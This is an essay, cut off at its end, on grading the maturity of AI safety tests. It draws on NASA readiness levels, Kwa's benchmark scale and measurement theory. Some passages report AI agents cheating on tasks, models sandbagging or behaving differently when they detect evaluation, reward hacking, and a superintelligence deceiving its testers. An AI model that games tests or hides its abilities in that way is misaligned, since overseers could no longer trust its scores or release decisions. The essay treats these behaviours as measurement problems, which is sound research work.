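# Maturity grades for AI safety evaluations, and what technology readiness levels show about their limits

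## Readiness levels, safety tests and deployment decisions

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade from 1 to 9 for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology, from a basic principle (1) to proven use in its intended setting (9). NASA devised the scale for spaceflight, and the US Defense Department and the European Union later adopted it. An AI safety test is any benchmark or evaluation used to judge whether an AI model is dangerous or misbehaves. Developers run such tests before a deployment decision, a choice to release, restrict or withhold a model, or to change its safeguards.

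Several people have proposed grading safety tests by stage of maturity, roughly as NASA grades hardware. The grade would describe the test and be separate from a model's score on it, so a model could score very well on a worthless test. Whether such a grade could show that a test is fit to support a release decision depends on what a readiness level records and what a safety test has to get right.

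### The nine levels

*Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, illustrates the technology readiness scale with an imaginary aircraft radio.

Level 1 is only science, such as paper studies of the basic properties that a radio might use. At level 2, somebody has thought of a use for those properties, but the idea is still on paper and unproven. The radio reaches level 3 when analysis and some tests of separate elements, such as a circuit, support the idea. GAO's radio example skips level 4, which the report defines elsewhere as crudely joining the basic pieces in a laboratory to find out whether they work together. At level 5, engineers have connected and tested hand-built versions of all the radio's basic elements. The parts sit on plywood with hand-made wiring between them, an arrangement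 engineers call a breadboard, so it may work like a radio without looking like one.

The radio reaches level 6 when engineers have successfully demonstrated a generic model, well beyond a breadboard, in a laboratory. It is not yet tailored to a particular aircraft. At level 7, the components are in a case that resembles the final design, and the engineers show the radio working aboard a surrogate for the intended aircraft. At level 8, the radio is in its final form, in the intended cockpit, and has passed tests alongside the other equipment it must work with. It reaches level 9 after operating successfully through several test missions.

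As the levels rise, the object being tested gets closer to the finished product, and the setting gets closer to real use. What counts as a realistic setting varies a good deal with the technology. Mankins (1995), in the NASA white paper *Technology Readiness Levels*, gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Whether it works depends on the combination of weightlessness, vacuum and the temperatures of space, so a model has to fly in space to reach even level 6. Mankins adds that the demonstration has to succeed to count.

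A readiness level also applies only to a particular design. A new engine for an existing launch vehicle doesn't take on the vehicle's level 9. Mankins would have it start over "at the appropriate level". NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* gives a stricter example, in which a major improvement to the space shuttle's fuel cells would start at level 1 even though the original design stayed at 9.

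The readiness level NASA required for a mission used to depend on the component. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), a history of the scale, reports that electronic circuitry could join a mission at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably 7. So NASA could not decide whether a technology could fly from its level alone. Someone also had to say what the technology was for and how much proof that use required.

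In a readiness assessment, a team identifies a programme's critical technologies and assigns each a readiness level based on evidence. A technology is critical if it is new, or used in a new way, and the system can't meet its requirements without it. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) states that an assessment is more than a single number, and that it neither assigns a risk level to the project nor predicts whether the project will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. An assessment can identify gaps in the evidence, but someone else then has to estimate the risk from them.

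The scale grew out of a problem NASA had in the 1970s, when its research projects too often produced concepts that later missions didn't use. According to Héder, managers compared successful and failed handovers and found that the successful projects had first brought their technology close to flight readiness. The NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974. *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems* (Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen, 1988), a conference paper that later writers usually date to 1989, set it out formally. According to *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018), Sadin and his co-authors wanted researchers, research managers and the people running flight programmes to agree on how mature a technology was. The top level then was a system that had proved adequate in space. John Mankins added levels 8 and 9 in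 the late 1980s, NASA was using all nine by 1991, and the 1995 white paper became the standard description.

### What a safety test consists of

A safety test has four parts: tasks, a scoring rule, some amount of elicitation, and a threshold. (People often say "the benchmark" and mean only the tasks.)

The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, open-ended problems, or jobs the model does with software tools. They stand in for something that can't be observed directly, such as skill at planning a cyberattack, which measurement specialists call the construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to define the construct precisely before running anything, and to write down what they have left out. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators.

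The scoring rule turns the model's output into a number. This is trivial for multiple choice. Open-ended work needs a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for each mark, which a human expert or a second language model applies. Someone then has to combine the marks, and how they do it can change the score considerably. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety-test results, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It takes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and in November 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. If there were ten runs of each scenario, and the agent had the same 8% chance of cheating every time, then scoring the same behaviour by the share of scenarios with at least one instance of cheating would give an expected score of 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Which rule is right depends on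 whether the reader cares about typical conduct or about whether cheating ever happens.

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompting, tools or further training, to get a model to show its full ability. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, that the prompt was poor, that the model refused to answer, or that it underperformed on purpose. This ambiguity is a serious problem in tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score is reassuring and testers can get one by making too little effort. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, therefore separates tests of a model's maximum capability from tests of its safeguards. Testers run the capability tests before safeguards are added, using every tool relevant to the threat, including further training. They run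 the safeguard tests afterwards, mainly using clever prompts, to see which harmful outputs the safeguards fail to block.

Effort can also inflate a score. If testers keep adjusting their prompts on the same questions they later report results for, the prompts end up fitted to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reserving some questions, typically 20–30% of the total, for the final run and not looking at them during tuning.

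Elicitation should presumably draw as much out of a model as a real attacker would, but developers don't always tie their methods to that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's published policy 50% on this point. The policy lists prompt engineering, further training and tool use, but doesn't argue that these match what the relevant attackers could do.

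### From a score to a release

A threshold connects a test to a decision. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name, in advance, abilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

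That threshold concerns people and weapons, but a test produces a score. To connect the two, a developer asks experts what currently stops the people it describes. If the obstacle for biological weapons is a lack of practical laboratory skill, the developer can test whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. If the model doesn't enable them, the obstacle remains, and the developer has some grounds for placing the model below the threshold. If it does, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or run a more expensive test, in which novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

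If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer may stop testing at that point.

Every step in this chain is a judgement that the score can't support. Laboratory skill may not be the real obstacle. Someone also has to decide how much the novices must improve for the help to count as "significant", and two careful people could easily pick different cut-offs.

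Crossing the capability threshold does not decide whether a model is released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes one threshold for abilities that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards, and a later one for whether training or deployment is acceptable. Some frameworks attach a fixed list of safeguards to the capability threshold, while others call for a new assessment of the overall risk once the safeguards are in place. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, helps explain the extra step because it treats a capability score as a measure of potential. Actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what its users intend, and any filter on its output.

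Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A test that suited a threshold's old wording may not suit the new wording, even if the test is unchanged.

### Validity, reliability and context of use

Three terms from measurement are useful for saying what can go wrong.

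Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated conclusion drawn from a test score, so a test can be called valid only with respect to a particular conclusion. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) includes stating the claim explicitly in the groundwork for any validation. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice virology quiz may be enough to conclude that a model knows a lot of virology. Concluding that the model would enable a novice to make a weapon requires far more evidence, particularly if what the novice struggles with is laboratory work.

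Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements or different graders give the same result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that language models' answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove deliberate randomness. It suggests running several trials per question, checking automated graders against human ones, and measuring how far graders agree. The virology quiz could do well on all of these checks and still support only the modest conclusion.

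Context of use is the stated decision, population and conditions for which a test result is meant to be used. A developer might test a model against someone who misuses it through the company's own online service. The result is little help in judging the danger from a thief who has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can retrain it to stop refusing, because that danger is different even when the model and tasks are the same.

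Hardly any of this is settled practice for AI. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### What it would mean for a test to work

A readiness level means that a technology has worked under conditions with a stated degree of realism. Everyone knows that an aircraft radio works if it carries speech, and the pilot notices when it fails.

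A safety test's software can run without crashing and its graders can agree with one another, yet its verdict can still be wrong. A test for the weapons threshold works if the models it clears really can't give novices significant help. Checking that requires another way of finding out what those models can do, and anyone who had a good one would hardly need the test. One partial solution is for a developer to run the expensive trial with novices on a few models and see whether the cheap test agreed with it. But the trial is also a simulation. The equivalent of a full mission would be an actual attack, which the test is meant to prevent.

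A record of real use is weaker evidence that a safety test works than that hardware works. If developers rely on a test for twenty releases and no catastrophe follows, the test may be good, or perhaps none of the models had the dangerous ability, the safeguards held, or nobody with bad intentions tried to use it. A pilot notices when a headset goes dead, but a test that misses a dangerous ability gives the same "below threshold" result as a correct test, so developers get no such warning.

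Operating conditions also change more for safety tests than for hardware. A radio flies through much the same air on every mission, but evaluators run a safety test on a new model each time, and some models may behave differently when they detect cues that they are being evaluated. Mankins would move a new engine back down the scale. It isn't clear whether an old test should also move down when it is used on a new model, or how far, and NASA's nine levels include no rule for this.

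## Proposals to grade AI safety tests by stage

Thomas Kwa's *Benchmark Readiness Level* is probably the closest thing to a NASA scale for safety tests. It is a short post with a table and a list, and Kwa presents the definitions as a draft. He is a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

Kwa proposes ranking properties of AI models, such as skill at hacking or a tendency to cheat, by how well people can measure them. But most of the levels describe a benchmark, so in practice a property's level is the quality of the best existing test for it.

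### Kwa's nine levels

Level 1 requires only a theoretical account of why a property matters for existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kwa's example is "adversarial competence", which the post lists under the risk of a model escaping. Level 2 requires a definition of the property that applies both to today's leading models and to future ones far smarter than people. Kwa places how much AI speeds up AI research at this level, along with whether a model has misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers didn't intend. At level 3, researchers have seen the behaviour, or all of its parts, in artificial settings and have some early measurements, though the method may have large flaws.

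A benchmark first exists at level 4, though it may test different skills than an ideal measure would. Kwa's example is CyBench, a set of hacking challenges from security competitions. A model could presumably be good at these challenges but bad at breaking into a company's network.

At level 5, the benchmark measures roughly the right thing, its method is documented and reproducible, and it has what Kwa calls "superhuman range", though doubts about its validity can remain. Kwa's example is software ability measured with "HCAST++", presumably an enlarged version of HCAST. HCAST is a set of METR software tasks with estimates of how long each takes a human professional.

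Level 6 is "production quality". The benchmark is highly valid, can measure performance far above human level and covers every sub-skill. Testers have run it on many leading models and tried hard to find faults in its validity, and other people can easily run it on their own systems.

Above level 6, Kwa wants tests that stand up to sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can. This is a current concern. A former METR researcher told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. At level 7, testers have checked the scores extensively against downstream outcomes and have made reasonable attempts to catch models manipulating their results.

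Kwa's example at level 7 is knowledge, measured by MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects) with fine-tuning, or further training. Presumably the idea is that if a model has been hiding what it knows, a little training on correct answers should sharply raise its score on questions it hasn't seen.

Kwa leaves level 8 undefined. A level 9 benchmark is highly valid in real-world settings and stays accurate even when the model is a superintelligence that may be trying to deceive its testers. Kwa gives no example for either level.

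NASA's scale has no counterpart to these top levels, since a radio never tries to look worse than it is.

The post ends with a draft list of 18 properties to grade, including persuasion, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and the ability to monitor smarter AIs. Kwa asks readers whether the idea is "doomed" and doesn't suggest making any level a condition for releasing a model.

### The case for staging

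There is a good case for a scale like this even if nobody uses it to approve a release. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended, among other things, mapping what can and can't be measured. Kwa's list, with a level beside each property, would be such a map.

Grading tests by stage would also give people a common vocabulary. "We ran an evaluation" can describe a contrived demonstration put together in a week or a test that several teams have spent years trying to break. Suppose a developer announces that a model has passed its tests for software autonomy and for misaligned goals. To an outsider, these look like two equal pieces of good news. If the announcement also gave Kwa's levels, 5 for autonomy and 2 for misaligned goals, the outsider would want to know what the model had passed in the second case,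 since at level 2 there isn't yet a benchmark to pass. Sadin and his co-authors wanted much the same from the original NASA scale.

Kwa places the abilities on the list, software and knowledge, at levels 5 and 7, and misaligned goals at level 2. That comparison could be very useful to somebody deciding what research to fund. The levels also suggest what to do next. For CyBench, the next step would be to find out whether scores track skill at real intrusions. For HCAST, it would be to cover the missing sub-skills and add harder tasks.

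A paragraph on each property would show the same gaps, but people are more likely to read and compare 18 numbers than 18 paragraphs. The numbers are only useful if different people applying the definitions would arrive at roughly the same ones.

### Grading METR's time-horizon tests

METR's time-horizon suite, a useful test case, has about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and includes part of HCAST. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled professional, often by timing people on it, and plots a model's success rate against that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) recounts how people have used benchmark scores like these as upper bounds on what AI can do. A developer needs such a bound to call a model safe.

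*Thomas Kwa's Shortform* gave a frank list of the suite's limitations nine months after METR's original paper, so graders have plenty of evidence to work with.

If the property is software ability, the suite clearly reaches level 4, because it exists. Whether it reaches level 5 depends on the meaning of "superhuman range". If the phrase means that the suite contains tasks no human could do, the suite does not reach level 5, because METR defines a task's length by how long a human needs. If it means that the suite can still distinguish between very strong models, the answer depends on the date. Kwa reported that the margin of error had historically been a factor of about two in each direction, that it was larger for the newest models, and that the suite was running short of tasks longer than two hours. By early 2026, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*,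 models were saturating the suite. On this reading, the suite may have reached level 5 when METR published it and dropped below it about a year later, although nobody had changed the tasks. Kwa's table has no rule for moving a test back down.

Level 6 has several conditions. The suite meets the condition of running on many leading models but probably fails the condition of covering every sub-skill, since all the tasks are self-contained and none involves going back and forth with a person. Kwa also reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by sight, though it's debatable whether that counts as a sub-skill of software ability. There is also no instruction for grading a test that meets only some of level 6's conditions. One obvious option is to base the grade on the weakest condition.

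Kwa's definition of level 7 mentions "extensive validity checks" but leaves unclear whether a benchmark has to do well on them. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix real faults in open-source software and automated tests check the fixes. In March 2026 METR reported that the maintainers of those projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass. This is the sort of check against a downstream outcome that Kwa has in mind, and the benchmark did badly on it. Mankins was clear that a NASA demonstration has to succeed to count. A similar rule for benchmarks would need a figure for how closely the score and the outcome must agree, and that figure would surely differ between a test of coding help and a test of weapons knowledge.

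The grade also depends on the property being measured. If a developer wants to judge how much a model speeds up AI research, the same suite looks more like level 4, a benchmark that may measure the wrong skills. Kwa explains that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up requires separate data on how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its work. Kwa's table lists AI research speed-up at level 2. The required reliability matters too. Kwa estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, and the whole suite contains fewer tasks than that.

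Two careful people could therefore give the suite a 4 and a 5 in the same month, and both could defend their grade from Kwa's text. Tighter definitions would settle some of this disagreement, but not which property the grade describes, so anyone quoting a level would also have to state the property.

### Apollo Research's comparison with aviation

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had already applied the idea of stages to the whole field of testing in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024). It describes three stages, with aviation as the example.

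In a nascent field, there are few agreed standards and researchers are mostly trying things out, as aviation pioneers did in the early 1900s when they were trying to get planes to fly reliably. During maturation, companies, academics and officials agree informally on good practice, but not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. Apollo dates this stage in aviation from about 1920 to 1950. A mature field has formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence, and settled consequences for each result. Aviation reached this stage after about 1960.

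In January 2024 Apollo considered AI evaluation a nascent field, and tests for dangerous abilities especially young. It cited a study in which slight changes to the format of a prompt moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also described how Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on the MMLU test using a new prompting technique, but lost when both models used a different one. Days later Microsoft narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's score with another new technique. If prompting can change how two well-known models rank on a well-known test, a low score on an obscure test of dangerous abilities isn't very reassuring.

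The examples are old now, and even at the time one reader objected that a moderate amount of further training would remove much of the sensitivity to prompts. Apollo's list of what a mature field should be able to state is still more relevant. It includes how much of the range of possible inputs a test covers, how well results on current models predict those on future ones, and whether testers can guarantee, for example, that the chance of a bad outcome in normal use is less than 1 in 10,000.

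Another reader doubted that aviation was a good guide. Aircraft are safe because engineers know the conditions a plane will meet, design for those, and keep the plane within them. A few variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of what matters. The inputs to a language model vary in vastly more ways. One of the post's authors agreed that aircraft were simpler but thought testers should still try to capture most of the variation, and added that they might find this impossible. The reply is sensible, but it leaves open whether tests of general-purpose models can ever reach Apollo's third stage.

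The two fields also need opposite kinds of proof. An airline needs to know that a plane can fly at least a certain distance, while a developer testing for danger needs to know that a model can do no more than a certain amount, whatever anyone tries with it, which is much harder to show. One reader suggested the lower goal of getting very good at finding alarming behaviour quickly, since a vivid demonstration would be enough to prompt action. The author answered that people would still treat "we ran all the evals and didn't find anything" as evidence of safety, especially once a release depended on the tests. The author seems to be right, since a developer relies on that kind of negative result when it places a model below a danger threshold because novices failed in the laboratory.

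### Scales that grade the AI system

Limiting the conditions, as engineers do with aircraft, is easier for an AI product that does one job. MLCommons (2025), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, asked experts which evaluations they would need if they were deciding whether to launch an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) that could place an order or issue a refund. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), published that December, presents the consortium's prototype scale for such products.

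An agent gets a separate grade for each task. R0 means some research evidence exists that it may be able to do the task, and R1 means an independent benchmark confirms that it can. An R2 agent also stays within its supported tasks. R3 has three parts that testers can assess in parallel: protecting confidential data, staying under the user's control, and coping with unusual circumstances. R4 means the agent resists attack and misuse, and R5 covers any remaining requirements, such as behaving predictably.

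All of these grades describe the agent, but the ladder also includes a two-step grade for tests. McGregor and colleagues separate research benchmarks, built for science or for improving models, from product benchmarks, built to inform people about real-world reliability. They treat the evidence from a research benchmark as one-sided. If every agent fails a flight-booking benchmark, no agent can book flights, but an agent that passes may have exploited a quirk of the test. In their imaginary example, an agent trained heavily on a research benchmark for running a corner shop does well enough to qualify for R1 testing and then fails.

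The researchers looked at four real tasks: airline booking, retail orders, phone support and running a vending machine. None had reached R1, although running a vending machine might have been close. The researchers knew of no benchmark rigorous enough to use at any level above R0.

To save effort, MLCommons plans to build the benchmarks for each level only once agents have reached the level below. This order makes sense for a shop, which won't buy an agent that can't do the job, however secure the agent is. It would work poorly for testing dangerous abilities, because a model that is useless at customer service might still help someone make a weapon.

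*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades a single released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes, based on 40 engineering features, such as a guarantee that the agent can't run forever. Language models rate each feature from 0 to 3, and fixed rules convert the ratings into stripes. A separate scale records the strength of the evidence, from documentation (weakest) to independent testing (strongest). An agent can't get more than two stripes unless it has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs.

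Naik and colleagues tried the scale on the code and documentation of 30 public agents. Seventeen got one stripe, one got two, and the other 12 were left undecided because the language models had not been given the necessary files. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. The judging was therefore fairly consistent, but the results depended heavily on which evidence the models were given. Naik and colleagues have not yet validated the levels, and they revised their rules after seeing the first results. Their separation of the rating from the strength of the evidence still seems worth copying for safety tests, because a developer's description of a test deserves very different weight from an outsider's attempt to break it.

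*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) stays closer to NASA's scale. It merges three earlier frameworks into a nine-level scale for AI projects, based mainly on where a project has been shown to work: in the laboratory, in realistic conditions, or in actual use. Known problems, such as doubts about whether the project may legally use its data, limit the level it can reach. Level 9 also requires monitoring after launch. A good result on a public benchmark is typical evidence that a project is at level 3, but *RAIL* does not grade the benchmark itself.

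They tested the scale on ten graduate theses, with a language model assigning the levels. There were no expert grades to compare with, so the results can't show which scale is most accurate, but they show how much the choice of scale matters. The same model gave the same theses an average of 4.7 using the original NASA level descriptions and 6.2 using those from an earlier adaptation to AI. With the adaptation, six of the ten theses reached level 7, a working prototype in its real setting. One of the six had reconstructed a single object with a real camera.

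## What measurement theory says about a single level

METR's time-horizon suite was awkward to grade because it met some of Kwa's conditions and failed others. People can't safely average levels, so scoring each condition separately and averaging the scores isn't a sound way to make every strength and weakness count towards one level.

### Averaging levels

Readiness levels form an ordinal scale, which means the numbers show order but not distance. Level 3 is higher than level 2, and level 5 is higher than level 4, but nobody has shown that the two steps are the same size. In *Limitations of Readiness Levels*, Malas, Nolte and Jackson (2011) make a related complaint from inside the US Air Force, that a level doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach.

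Since only the order matters, a committee could label five levels 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 instead of 1 to 5 without losing any information. That relabelling can change which of two sets of grades has the higher average, whereas converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes which week was warmer on average. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts the psychologist S. S. Stevens's argument that people should use only statistics whose conclusions stay the same when one set of numbers is replaced by an equally legitimate one. For an ordinal scale, every relabelling that keeps the order is legitimate.

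Averages of levels don't survive. Suppose graders score two safety tests from 1 to 5 on the realism of the tasks, the consistency of the scoring, and the effort that went into elicitation:

| | Realism | Scoring | Elicitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, levels 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Test B, levels 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Test A, relabelled | 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Test B, relabelled | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |

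Test A leads by 12 to 11 with the original labels, but test B leads by 20 to 18 with the new ones, although the tests and the graders' opinions of them are the same. (Dividing by three to get averages wouldn't change which test leads.) The new labels make the step from 2 to 3 worth four points instead of one, and only test A has a grade of 2. Somebody might have good reasons to think that this step is larger than the others, but then they know more than the order of the levels and should say how they know it.

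The ranking by average doesn't always depend on the labels. Sorted from lowest to highest, A's levels are 2, 5, 5 and B's are 3, 4, 4. B is higher in the first position and A in the other two, so which one has the higher average depends on the labels. A third test with 3, 5, 5 would be at least as high as B in every position and higher in two, so its average would be higher than B's under any labels that keep the order. Anyone who still averages levels can use this comparison to check whether a ranking depends on the labels.

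Teachers often average grades, usually without problems. Averaging assumes that the steps between grades are roughly equal, which is often reasonable when little depends on the result. It is riskier when a developer wants to know whether a test can support a release, because the average also lets excellent scoring make up for unrealistic tasks, even though scoring the wrong tasks consistently doesn't make the test useful.

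### Taking the lowest dimension

Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, identify which ways of combining levels remain valid when the levels are relabelled. If all the dimensions share one ordinal scale, the lowest value, the median and the highest value are allowed, but the mean is not.

By the lowest dimension, B beats A by 3 to 2, and after relabelling by 6 to 2. By the median, A beats B by 5 to 4, and after relabelling by 8 to 7. So the mathematics permits two rules that disagree about which test is better, and somebody has to choose between them on other grounds. For safety tests the lowest dimension seems the better choice, because a serious fault in any one of these dimensions can make a low score meaningless. (BenchRisk, a rating scheme for AI benchmarks, publishes both a mean and a minimum.)

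The lowest-dimension rule also has a weakness, because it assumes that the dimensions share a scale. If the realism levels are relabeled 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the other two dimensions stay the same, test A scores 6, 5, 5 and test B scores 8, 4, 3. A's lowest score is 5 and B's is 3, so A now ranks higher. Taking the lower of a 2 for realism and a 3 for elicitation only makes sense if somebody has already decided that level 2 realism is worse than level 3 elicitation, and numbering both sets of definitions 1 to 5 doesn't settle that. If the scales are truly separate, two tests can safely be compared only when one is at least as high as the other on every dimension, and neither A nor B is.

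Vasquez and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their readiness scale for AI projects, because one of the frameworks they merged used dimensions with anywhere from five to nine levels. The limits, or caps, they set for known problems avoid it. Each cap is a level on the main scale, so the caps can be compared directly and the lowest one taken. Each cap is still a judgement, but readers can see it and dispute it.

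Vasquez and colleagues treat missing information as neutral and apply a cap only when there is explicit evidence of a problem. That's reasonable for grading a thesis from a description of it, but it would be bad for safety tests, because a developer could avoid a cap on elicitation by not describing its elicitation at all.

The rule also discards a lot of information. A test at 2, 2, 2 gets the same grade as one at 2, 5, 5, and a team could work for a year on improving its scoring without changing the grade. Publishing all three numbers avoids this.

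### The System Readiness Level

Defence engineers have already had this argument, over an index that multiplies levels as well as averaging them.

A readiness level describes one technology, but systems often fail at the connections between technologies. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter partly because one piece used metric units and another, evaluated separately, used English units. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) therefore grades the connections too. Its integration readiness level (IRL) runs from 1, where engineers have only identified an interface between two technologies, to 9, where the connection has worked on real missions. The system readiness level (SRL) combines both kinds of level into one number for the whole system.

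The calculation starts by dividing every level by 9, so that the top level becomes 1. A technology's connection to itself counts as 1, and a missing connection counts as 0. The figure for technology i is then

SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁ + IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂ + … + IRLᵢₙ × TRLₙ) ÷ mᵢ

where n is the number of technologies and mᵢ is the number of them that technology i connects to, counting itself. The SRL of the system is the plain average of these figures. Sauser and colleagues match ranges of it to phases of a defence programme: 0.60 to 0.79 means the system belongs in development and demonstration, 0.80 to 0.89 in production, and 0.90 or more in operation.

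A small case comes from the index's fiercest critic. Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, takes three technologies at readiness levels 9, 6 and 6. The connection between the first and second is at level 1, the one between the second and third is at level 7, and the first and third aren't connected. The three figures are:

- Technology 1: (1 + 0.11 × 0.67) ÷ 2 = 0.54
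- Technology 2: (0.11 × 1 + 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67) ÷ 3 = 0.43
- Technology 3: (0.78 × 0.67 + 0.67) ÷ 2 = 0.59

The average is 0.52. When Kujawski adds a connection at level 9 between the first and third technologies, the average rises to 0.58. The third technology's figure rises to 0.73, which is higher than the 0.67 it would get for its readiness level alone. The almost non-existent connection between the first and second technologies does not improve.

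A bad connection can lower the SRL less in a larger system. In a chain of ten technologies, all at level 9, every connection might be at level 9 except one in the middle at level 1. The two technologies beside that connection would get 0.70 each and the other eight would get 1, so the SRL would be 0.94. That would put the system in the operational range, although the two halves of the chain couldn't yet work together.

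Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, calls the matrix operations behind the index "meaningless" because both sets of levels are ordinal, and worries that several major defence programmes had adopted the index without enough scrutiny. Kujawski also objects that averages hide weak parts, which they would do even if the levels were proper measurements. An example borrowed from Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* illustrates this. A pool of borrowers who all have a credit score of 615 is much safer than a pool with half at 550 and half at 680, although both pools average 615.

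Kujawski proposes instead reporting the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level side by side, or simply counting the items at each level. The three-technology system would get (6, 1), which clearly shows that the integration level of 1 needs attention. Kujawski concedes that this pair doesn't estimate cost, schedule or risk either.

Sauser and colleagues anticipated some of this. They compare the index to a student's grade point average, which also puts numbers on ordered grades, and they accept that one system's SRL therefore can't be compared with another's, just as a 3.2 in physics can't be compared with a 3.8 in biology. They also tell managers not to judge a system on the composite alone. In their worked example, a naval system with 20 technologies has an SRL of 0.76. One of those technologies is at readiness level 9 but has two connections at level 5, so its own figure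 is 0.58, a whole phase behind the system. A manager can use that figure to decide where to spend money. Checking the figure for each part would also reveal the gap in the ten-part chain.

Kujawski replies that a grade point average at least doesn't multiply grades together. Kujawski also says that the effort to take a sensor from level 5 to 7 is unrelated to the effort to take a power system from 5 to 7. Kujawski reproduces an email in which Sauser answered that the index "has been working well with all of our customers and stakeholders".

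Both could be right. Drawing up the matrix makes engineers look at every connection, which is probably worth doing whatever they calculate afterwards. GAO reports that several development programmes have used the wider method successfully, though it has a much shorter record than ordinary readiness assessments. But their success doesn't show that 0.80 is the right point to start production. Fixed ranges for all systems also seem hard to reconcile with the warning against comparing systems, even if Sauser and colleagues add that organisations should check the ranges against their own circumstances.

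Later repairs have mostly addressed masking, where a mature component hides an immature one. Ross (2016), in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels*, tries to prevent this by requiring that a system's number never exceed its technology level, but the new formula still multiplies levels and averages the products. Tan, Ramirez-Marquez and Sauser (2011), in *A probabilistic approach to system maturity assessment*, use probabilities to allow for a real but different problem, the subjectivity of the people assigning the levels.

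In *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013) list four properties that a system index should have and find that tropical algebra has them. Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the minimum, so an average can no longer hide a weak connection. But it also replaces multiplication with addition, so the levels still get added together and the ordinal problem remains. A pair of levels 2 and 5 ranks above a pair of 3s, by 7 to 6, but ranks below it under the earlier relabelling, by 10 to 12.

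A manager who used the index to decide which component to fix first could get a different answer depending on the method used to calculate it. In *System Readiness*, Austin, Homberger and York support the index but describe it as still experimental. They calculate it for a four-part example using the original method, a rebalanced version and a tropical one. Component C is the least ready by the first two methods, at 0.185 and 1.667 on their respective scales, but component A is the least ready by the tropical method, at 2.5 against 3.5 for C.

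### Validity belongs to a use

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing, give reasons to think that what a single grade rates isn't a property of the test. If they are right, better arithmetic wouldn't fix the grade.

Messick held the view described earlier, that validity belongs to a conclusion drawn from a score. He also wanted judgements of validity to cover the actions people base on scores and the consequences of using the test.

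Kane turned this into a procedure. Whoever wants to use a score should write out the chain of inferences from the performance to the decision, and then check each link. Suppose a model gets 40% on a hundred questions about why laboratory procedures fail, and a developer concludes that releasing it is acceptable. The chain would go roughly like this:

1. Scoring: the marks reflect how good the answers were.
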